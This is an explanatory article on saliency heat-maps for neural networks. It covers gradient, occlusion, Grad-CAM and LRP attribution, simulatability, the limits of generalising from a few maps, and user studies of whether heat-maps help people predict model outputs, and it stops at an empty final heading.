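# Heat-maps and visualisations of neural networks: why they are hard to use across a whole dataset and open to biased reading

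## What are heat-maps, and what does it mean to simulate a network?

A heat-map is an overlay that colours each part of a neural network's input by how much that part mattered to one of the network's outputs. The input is often a photograph or a medical scan. If the output is the score for "dog", the strongest colours might lie over the dog's face. Researchers also call these overlays saliency maps, and they draw them for text and tables, where the parts are words or columns. A feature visualisation, by contrast, is an image that a computer generates to strongly activate a chosen neuron or channel inside the network, which is called a unit.

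People turned to heat-maps because neural networks are hard to interpret. An image classifier passes pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each class. The calculation depends on millions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by a person. A heat-map reduces all this to one picture for one input, and that picture is usually clear. Using several heat-maps to predict what the network will do on thousands of other inputs is much harder. Readers may also see in the pictures what they already believed.

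### Three ways to compute a heat-map

The colours in a heat-map represent numbers computed by an attribution method. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form. For an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on (pixels, for instance) and a network's score S(x) for one class, the method returns a number Rᵢ for each feature, meant to be that feature's contribution to S(x). Software then arranges the numbers in the shape of the image and colours them, usually red where a feature raises the score and blue where it lowers it. Each heat-map therefore describes one input and one output, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

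The simplest choice is the gradient:

Rᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) arrived at it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by starting from a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. One backward pass computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, so their maps show how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

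A second method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just a Black Box* that this improved the maps considerably. They read the product as a first-order estimate of how much the score would change if the input went to zero. They also pointed out a weakness of all gradient-based maps. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. The gradient through such a unit is then also zero, even though a larger change to the input might switch the unit on.

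Occlusion does without gradients. It covers part of the input and measures what happens:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with part i covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For one photograph, the most probable label was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. This method measures changes in the output rather than estimating them, and it does not require access to the network's internals. It is slow because every position requires another run of the network. The resulting map also depends on the size of the hidden patch. In a test by Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

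Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced another common method, Grad-CAM. It works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the picture. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a small map, 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, which software stretches over the image. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map separates the two animals well, but it is too coarse to show which details of the cat led to the label "tiger cat".

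Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit's share is divided among the units below it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed to its activation, until the shares reach the pixels. Apart from bias terms, the total stays the same from layer to layer, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. LRP is also fast. On the network VGG-16, they produced about 204 LRP maps per second, against 2.4 with occlusion. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that, for networks built from piecewise linear steps, LRP in its basic form reduces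 to gradient times input, so it differs less from the gradient methods than it appears to.

### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose an image has only four pixels, a, b, c and d, and the score is

f = 2a + 0b − c + 3d

For the input (3, 5, 2, 0), the score is 6 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 4. The table gives the heat-maps for this input. It includes two versions of occlusion, one that replaces the covered pixel with 0 and one that replaces it with 1.

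| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Occlusion with 0 | Occlusion with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| d | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Pixel d has the largest entry in the gradient map (2, 0, −1, 3) but a zero in the gradient-times-input map (6, 0, −2, 0). Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how fast the score would move if a pixel changed. Gradient times input measures how much each pixel contributed to the present score of 4, and d contributed nothing because its value is zero. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language processing, calls the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency.

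Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an example about investing. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into one investment plus 10 times the amount put into another. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. But an extra dollar would become $10 in the second investment and only $1.05 in the first.

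A reader who has only the gradient-times-input map cannot tell how changing pixel d would affect the score. The blank at d suggests that the pixel does not matter, but setting d to 1 raises the score to 7. Dividing each entry by the pixel's value recovers the weights for a (6/3 = 2), b (0/5 = 0) and c (−2/2 = −1). For d the division is 0/0, so the weight could be anything. The map shows the same blank for b, which never matters, and d, which happened to be off.

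Occlusion with 0 gives exactly the same result as gradient times input here, and Ancona and colleagues proved that this holds for any linear model. Occlusion with 1 gives d an entry of −3, because covering d now raises the score. No way of removing a pixel is neutral, and the choice of filler affects the map.

The methods differ more when the network includes even one non-linear step. Let the output be g = max(0, f − 5). At the same input, f is 4, so g is 0 and the gradient is zero for every pixel. Both gradient-based maps are therefore blank. Occlusion with 0 still highlights c, because removing c raises f to 6 and g to 1. None of the three maps shows that setting d to 1 would raise g to 2. A map with one number per pixel can't represent the effects of pixels in combination. Ancona and colleagues showed more generally that none of the methods they compared can account for the removal of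 every possible set of pixels unless the network behaves linearly.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisations start from the network and not from an input. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score for a class and the second term is a penalty that keeps the pixel values small. The procedure begins with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score, while the network's weights stay fixed. The activation of any other unit can take the place of the class score. A simpler alternative is to search a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest image patches for each of a selection of channels, next to a reconstruction of the structure in each patch that had excited the channel. In one case the nine patches seemed to have little in common,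 and only the reconstructions suggested that the channel responded to grass in the background. How far anyone can rely on either sort of picture is a question with its own experiments.

### Two meanings of "simulatable"

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on what a person can do afterwards. One common standard is simulatability, a word with two meanings in the literature. In the stricter sense, set out in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction, in reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the four-pixel score. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) concludes that a linear regression or a decision tree always meets the standard and a neural network never does. Lipton, however, thought that a linear model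 with a great many features, or a very deep tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the strict meaning, and caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect the whole model at once. A heat-map cannot make an image classifier simulatable in this sense, because it does not shorten the calculation.

The other meaning concerns only behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) uses the word in much the same way. The person need not know the calculation. Someone who has watched a classifier for a month may predict its outputs well without having seen its weights. This is the fairer standard for heat-maps, so from here on "simulatability" means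 how well a person can predict a network's output on a given input.

Hase and Bansal took two tests of whether a person can simulate a network from a 2017 review by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the network's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output after a change to the input. For the four-pixel score, a forward question would ask for the score of (1, 1, 1, 1), which is 4. A counterfactual question would show (3, 5, 2, 0) with its score and heat-map, and ask for the score after d changes to 1. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that people edit the input themselves until the output changed. Hase and Bansal supplied the edited inputs instead, because this is easier to run at scale.

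Forward tests are easy to get wrong. In the original proposal, people saw the explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. For example, the entries of the gradient-times-input map above add up to 4, which is the score. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They first measured each person's accuracy on the same examples without explanations, as a baseline. They also balanced the test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, since a good classifier is usually correct, a person could do well by naming the correct answer every time, without learning anything about the classifier.

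### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a network's output on one input. A global explanation is a statement about its behaviour over a whole class of inputs. "The score for this photograph came mostly from the grass" is local, and "the network recognises sheep by the grass around them" is global. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently, for the contrast between the gradient and gradient times input.)

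A linear model's gradient map is a global explanation because it is the same for every input. For the four-pixel score it is always (2, 0, −1, 3), whereas the gradient-times-input map changes with each input. For image networks, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) observes that a certain pixel can hardly be said to always contribute in a similar way, so many methods attribute locally. The same pixel may fall on an ear in one photograph and on the sky in the next. Lipton warned that even moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score did.

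A local explanation is sometimes enough, as when a person refused a loan wants the reasons for that one decision. But auditors have to approve or reject a system for cases that have not yet come up. Samek and colleagues describe tissue images with artefacts that are unrelated to the diagnosis but happen to correlate with it in a small dataset. A heat-map that highlights such an artefact in one image matters to an auditor mainly because the network may rely on the same cue in the next thousand patients. Auditors checking for discrimination also have to consider many decisions together, for example to find out whether a tool that predicts reoffending treats people differently by race (one of Lipton's examples).

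Researchers also want general statements, and often base them on a few pictures. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether their classifier locates objects or only uses the surroundings. They showed occlusion maps for three test photographs and concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". That may well be true of their network, but they drew a global conclusion from three local explanations, which requires assuming that the other images would have given the same result.

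Another difficulty is that heat-maps show where in the image a network's decision came from but not what the network detected there (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*). A global explanation has to identify what was detected, because "the upper left corner" means nothing across a thousand different photographs. The reader has to look at the coloured regions and supply the word, such as "grass", "ear" or "copyright tag".

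## Why do clear single heat-maps not add up to an understanding of a dataset?

A person can name what one coloured region of a heat-map shows in a few seconds. Doing this for a whole dataset takes much longer, but time is the easiest problem to deal with. Someone who saves time by reading only a sample may miss a strategy the network rarely uses, and someone who reads every map still has to notice what the maps have in common. Even someone who read every map and noticed the common features would have no rule to apply to the next image.

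### Reading time

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, has a validation set of 50,000 images. At one heat-map per image and ten seconds per map, the reading takes

50,000 × 10 s = 500,000 s ≈ 139 hours

or about three and a half working weeks. This allows for only one output per image. A reader who also wants the map for the runner-up class needs twice as long.

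Ten seconds per map is an assumption, but it is close to the times measured in at least one experiment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) timed 283 people as they predicted which university students would drop out. Each person judged 15 students, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. About three quarters of the participants also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion. The second decision took a median of 5.9 seconds and a mean of 13.2 seconds. The mean is the better guide to a total, and at that rate the 50,000 maps would take 183 hours. The explanations covered a small table of facts, though, and photographs may take more or less time.

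Many participants in Spillner and colleagues' study skimmed the explanations. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed an instruction hidden in one explanation. Skimming did not make their decisions less accurate, but an auditor is looking for odd details, which skimmers tend to miss. Participants also spent 46% less time on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. A good classifier is right about most images, so an auditor working through its heat-maps would agree with it most of the time.

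Experiments usually show people far fewer explanations than a dataset would yield. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, treats human patience as a budget B, the number of explanations a person will look at, and sets B to 6 or 10 in its experiments. In a user study that Fel describes, participants saw five explained images before predicting the classifier's output on seven new ones. The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) began with three explanations. Experimenters chose all these numbers, so we can't tell from them how many maps an engineer or auditor opens at work. Evidence about human readers is also scarce. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of explainable AI papers report evidence from a human evaluation.

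### What a sample misses

The obvious economy is to read a random sample. Suppose the network follows some strategy, such as reading a copyright tag, on 0.5% of images, which is 250 of the 50,000. A single random map misses the strategy with probability 0.995, and 30 random maps all miss it with probability

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the sample size n has to satisfy 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

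n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

which means 598 maps. The table repeats the calculation for other strategies. It treats the draws as independent, which is close enough for small samples from a large set.

| Share of images | Images in 50,000 | Chance that 30 maps miss it | Maps for a 95% chance of one case | Reading time at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 21% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 500 | 74% | 299 | 50 minutes |
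| 0.5% | 250 | 86% | 598 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 50 | 97% | 2,995 | 8 hours 19 minutes |

A reader can therefore see most strategies once in an afternoon. But one odd map among 598 looks like an accident, and a careful reader would want to see several before suspecting a strategy. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five, they would need to read about 1,830 maps, which takes five hours.

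The rare cases may matter most, because a classifier that has learned a shortcut tends to fail on the few images where the shortcut suggests the wrong class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that validation sets can contain too few such images for choosing reliably between models, and that software for clustering heat-maps also performed poorly when the imbalance was severe.

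### Patterns lie between maps

A coloured copyright tag in one photograph is only a detail. It becomes evidence of a strategy when it recurs, and a recurrence is a relation between maps. A set of n maps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

- 30 maps: 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs
- 598 maps: 598 × 597 / 2 = 178,503 pairs
- 50,000 maps: 50,000 × 49,999 / 2 = 1,249,975,000 pairs, about 1.25 billion

Comparing every pair of maps in the full set, at ten seconds a pair, would take 396 years without a break. In a typical sample of 598 maps, three show the strategy from the last example, so three of the sample's 178,503 pairs would show it in both maps.

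Readers form an idea of the pattern and check each map against it instead of comparing every pair. This takes one look per map. It works well once they have the right idea, but until then, the number of pairs measures how much there is to search.

It is also unclear what to measure when comparing two heat-maps. In an example from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the ears are brighter in one cat photograph's heat-map than in another's, but this difference does not show how important ears are to the class "cat". The problem is smaller with text because the same word appears in many documents, and *Why Should I Trust You?* combines each word's importance across them. For photographs, its method would need a property for comparing regions of different images, such as a colour histogram, which the paper leaves to future work.

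A computer can compare explanations once they have names. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) splits the images that show some behaviour into two random halves and lists the k most frequent explanations in each. It then divides the number of explanations that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. A result of 1 means the halves agree completely, and 0 means the explanations depend entirely on the sample. Someone reading heat-maps by hand could do something similar by writing down the patterns in 300 maps and then looking for them in 300 others.

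### A heat-map carries no rule for the next input

Now suppose that a tireless reader has studied all 50,000 maps and compared every pair. Simulatability concerns image 50,001, and the maps may not settle what the network will do with it. A network with a single pixel is enough to show this. Let the dataset consist of three images, with pixel values 0, 1 and 2, and consider two possible scores:

f(x) = 2x

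g(x) = 2x + x²(x − 1)²(x − 2)²

The extra term in g and its slope are both zero at 0, 1 and 2. The two networks therefore give the same outputs (0, 2 and 4) and the same gradient maps on the whole dataset. Their maps for gradient times input and for occlusion with 0 are also the same. But for a new image with pixel value 3, f gives 6 and g gives 42.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of example into a theory. It starts from a class of functions to which the model might belong. An observer who sees the model's output at a point x₀ can discard every function that gives a different output there. If the observer also sees the explanation, they can discard every function that would have a different explanation. The explanation counts as informative only if the set of functions that remains is less complex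 than the set left by the output alone. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

Under this definition, a gradient is informative if the observer knows that the model is linear. It is uninformative if the model may have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, since the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle, or if the observer knows only that the model is differentiable. Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for SHAP when the model may be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP is an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features.

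These proofs assume the observer knows almost nothing about the model, but a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function. Günther and colleagues also worked with tabular data rather than photographs. They showed that gradients become informative again if the observer knows a limit on their size and rate of change, or if the explanation comes with a radius within which it is guaranteed to stay nearly the same. An ordinary heat-map comes with neither. Pooling many local explanations doesn't easily solve the problem. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proved that checking a pool of them for basic consistency can take an extremely large number of queries when the inputs have many dimensions.

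A single heat-map doesn't show when its explanation applies to other inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explanations that do, in the form of if-then rules called "anchors". For example, if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict an income of at most $50,000. A reader can easily tell which other people this rule covers. Two such rules covered 65% of the inputs to an income classifier with high precision, and two others covered 81% of the inputs to a classifier of hospital readmissions. Photographs are harder to cover with such rules. The anchor for one picture of a zebra was a set of regions in that picture. When those regions were kept fixed and random images filled the rest, the network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, but the rule applies only to images that contain the same patches.

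Related evidence comes from language models that explain their own answers in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations that stated a criterion the model also applied could help people predict its next answer. When a follow-up question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed, participants had no stable rule to extrapolate from.

People often supply a rule themselves. The nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed mostly read explanations correctly when they contained the answer, but when it was missing they tended to fill the gap with plausible assumptions about how the explanation worked. Further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more maps may not fix a misreading of the first few.

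### ExSum: turning an impression into a testable rule

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined how people get from a few explanations to a general belief. They describe the usual reasoning as a chain:

input → mathematical description → high-level interpretation

A heat-map is a set of numbers with an exact definition. Its interpretation is what a person makes of it, for example "the classifier relies on positive words". People interpret the heat-maps for several inputs and then merge these interpretations into a general one. Both steps are informal, so there is nothing to check. Zhou and colleagues proposed generalising before interpreting. The reader states a rule about the numbers for all inputs, measures how good the rule is, and then interprets it. They compare this to judging a classifier's accuracy. One correct prediction doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because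 random guessing between two classes is right half the time, so people compute a score on a test set.

An ExSum rule has two parts. One determines which words the rule applies to, and the other gives a range in which their heat-map values should fall. Three numbers describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of the covered words whose values do fall in the range.
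- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the value of a random word would fall in the range.

Sharpness is needed because a rule can always reach 100% validity by allowing every possible value.

One example is a sentiment classifier for film reviews, with word heat-maps computed by SHAP and scaled to lie between −1 and 1. In one positive review, "memorable" has the highest value, 0.479, and "for" has −0.02. These two values are weak evidence that the classifier generally responds to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". The first half of that claim can be written as the rule that every word more positive than "memorable" (according to sentiment scores supplied with the dataset) has a value between 0.479 and 1. The rule covers 1.6% of words and holds for 3.1% of those, so out of 10,000 words it would apply to 160 and hold for about five.

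The rule's sharpness is 99.8%, so a random word falls in its range only 0.2% of the time. Strongly positive words do so about fifteen times as often, so the impression had some basis, but the rule is still false for almost all of them. Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises validity to 90.4% but cuts sharpness to 28.6%. The rule is then usually right, but 71.4% of all words would satisfy it. The idea that the classifier ignores stop words such as "the" and "of" is also weakly supported, since only 64% of them have values between −0.05 and 0.05.

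### Inspecting 1, 10 or 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues then simulated readers who form rules after inspecting 1, 10 or 30 explanations. One kind of reader starts with beliefs, for instance that stop words have values within 0.05 of zero, and adjusts them to the examples. A second kind uses only the data and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the values seen. A third makes a separate rule for every word, allowing a margin of 0.03 on each side. The table gives validity and then sharpness, in per cent, averaged over five random draws of explanations.

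| Reader and rule | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, positive words | 63 / 57 | 71 / 52 | 66 / 56 |
| Beliefs, stop words | 58 / 53 | 56 / 56 | 57 / 55 |
| Data only, positive words | 45 / 56 | 75 / 32 | 82 / 26 |
| Data only, stop words | 73 / 33 | 84 / 25 | 86 / 24 |
| One rule per word | 41 / 68 | 68 / 48 | 78 / 39 |

With a single explanation, the results depend heavily on which one the reader draws. The validity of the data-only rule for positive words had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points with one explanation, against 6 points with 30. Reading more explanations makes the data-only rules more valid but also vaguer. After 30 explanations, the rule for positive words is right 82% of the time, but 74% of all words would fall in its range anyway. The reader with one rule per word ends up with more than 500 rules. Similar words have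 very different ranges, and the rules cover only about half of the words in the test sentences.

The readers with beliefs hardly improve. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that strong prior beliefs can lead to wrong conclusions. But the lack of improvement is partly a result of how they built the simulation, which for stop words always gives the prior range half the weight, however many examples the reader has seen. A milder view is also possible, because after 30 explanations the belief-based rule for positive words is right 66% of the time, against 44% for a random word. That is a wider margin over chance than the data-only rule has.

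For comparison, Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules of their own from 300 sentences, with software that tuned the ranges. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules covered every word with 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness, which means a random value would have satisfied them about 74% of the time. They call the resulting understanding crude. But they also found that the values of stop words lean positive, apparently because removing these words makes a sentence ungrammatical and the classifier then scores it as more negative. A few maps could easily have hidden this pattern.

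ExSum measures how well a rule predicts heat-map values, but someone could predict those values perfectly and still be unable to predict the network's output. It also relies on properties that words have before anyone looks at a heat-map, such as a sentiment score or a part of speech, and regions of a photograph don't come with such labels.

### When a single heat-map is enough

A few heat-maps can still reveal a fault, which is often why people look at them. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the header that have nothing to do with religion. That one explanation was enough to raise suspicion. A count then showed that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the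 atheism class. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, against 69.0% for a version trained after people had removed many such words.

The reply is right about claims that something happens at least once. If a map is faithful, it can show that the network used a header word or a watermark on this input, and so refute the claim that it never does. It cannot show how often this happens. Nor can a handful of clean maps show that it never happens. If 30 random maps contain no sign of a strategy, the largest share of images that it could still govern, at 95% confidence, is

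1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

or about 4,750 of the 50,000 images.

The best way to choose maps also depends on the purpose. *Why Should I Trust You?* selects explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. People who saw six explanations chosen this way were much better at picking the sounder of two classifiers than people who saw six random ones. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same selection method usually made general rules less valid, because it under-represented common words. With ten explanations, the validity of the data-only rule for stop words fell from 84% to 72%.

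Once a heat-map has raised a suspicion about a feature, researchers can usually test it by changing the feature and running the model many times. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, where they prove that, for reasonably rich classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how the output responds when a feature changes. To test the effect of a watermark on chest X-rays, researchers can find the images that have it, cover it in each one and count how many outputs change. They don't have to look at 50,000 images to do this, but they do have to think of the watermark first.

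## Do heat-maps help people predict what a network will do?

A heat-map gives no rule for predicting the network's output on a new input, but people can learn a good deal from examples without one. Only experiments can show whether they learn enough from heat-maps to predict what a network will do. The basic design is a forward test in which only some participants see heat-maps. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures the effect of the heat-maps.

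### Small gains on new inputs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran such an experiment with 64 people who had a technical background. The network was a version of VGG-16 that recognises 20 kinds of object in photographs. Participants looked at 14 test photographs. For seven, they predicted whether the network would report a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would report a horse. For each test photograph, they could consult 12 similar ones with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw an LRP heat-map beside each of the 12 examples. Nobody saw a heat-map of the test photograph itself, because it could have revealed the answer.

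Participants with heat-maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). It equals 8.5 correct answers out of 14 photographs instead of 7.7.

The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, six times correctly and four times by mistake. Someone who answered "yes" every time would therefore have scored 71%, which is better than the average participant with heat-maps. The comparison is a little unfair, because participants did not know the mix of cases and the test left out photographs where the network correctly reported nothing. Still, they had plenty of examples to learn how readily this network reports a cat or a horse.

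The heat-maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. For participants who saw heat-maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Without heat-maps the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality.

Alqaraawi and colleagues give several reasons why noticing a feature did not lead to much better predictions. A map that highlights a horse's legs does not show how far the score would fall without them, or whether legs seen from another angle would count. Brightness and contrast can also affect the output, but they are properties of the whole image, so the map highlights no region for them. The maps for misses were nearly blank because a heat-map shows the evidence the network detected, and a miss happens when it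 detects too little.

Hase and Bansal looked for the same kind of gain with text and tables. Their 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 answers in forward and counterfactual tests. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the five most important words or facts, each with a weight.
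- Anchor gives an if-then rule.
- The prototype method shows the most similar training example, and which words or facts made it similar.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverses the output.
- The composite combines the other four.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the explanations, with the 95% margin of error. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

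| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

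Only two of the 20 changes are larger than their margins: LIME on the income table and the prototype method in counterfactual tests. With a 5% threshold, about one result in 20 would exceed its margin by chance even if none of the explanations helped. But the margins are so wide that the tests could easily miss a real gain of five points. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results with caution.

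One test item shows how an explanation can fail. The network had rated a review positive, and participants had to predict its rating after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The edit made the rating negative. LIME's five words for the original review included all three that were changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. Someone reading these weights would have no reason to expect that changing three words would reverse the rating. Of the 13 answers given with some kind of explanation, seven were correct, about as many as guessing would give.

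### Wolves, leaves and foxes

An average gain of a few points can hide large differences between tasks. In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared three tasks with about 240 people each:

- In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that people cannot tell apart by shape.
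- In the third, a network trained on ImageNet often confused two species, the kit fox and the red fox.

For the huskies and the foxes, half of the examples were ones the network got wrong, so naming the true animal would not work. In each of three rounds, participants saw five examples and then seven new images without heat-maps. Each person saw only one kind of map or none. A control group saw overlays computed from the image alone, in case any coloured picture made people pay more attention.

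The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat-map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Overlay unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
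| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 21 points, which is a large effect for 15 examples. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. On the leaves, the best methods added about ten points. On the foxes, no method did better than showing no heat-map.

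Colin and colleagues attribute this to heat-maps showing which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. The biased classifier used the background, so a person who sees the snow highlighted can recognise it and predict how the classifier will label the next image. The two fox species differ in finer details. A map that highlights the ears in both does not show whether the network responds to their width, their length or the colour of the fur.

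They checked this idea by cutting out the highlighted regions and using software to measure how similar those regions looked across the two classes. The heat-maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and the fox regions were highly similar for every method. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because there were only three tasks and the heat-maps failed only on the foxes. Any other difference between the foxes and the other two tasks would produce much the same correlation.

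The wider literature is just as mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments and interviews about heat-maps for images. In the 47 that compared giving people heat-maps with giving them no explanation, heat-maps improved performance in 26, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They show only whether a study found an effect, not how large it was.

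Müller found that the benefits of heat-maps depended on what a task required people to work out, which can differ even when the instructions are the same. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, all three groups had to predict a network's output, but one had to spot a bias, one had to learn a successful strategy, and one had to understand why the network mixed up two similar classes. The evidence in Müller's review supported heat-maps most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a bug. Even then, in two of the studies, people who saw heat-maps were less willing to recommend a faulty network for sale but did not reject it outright.

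### When the network is wrong

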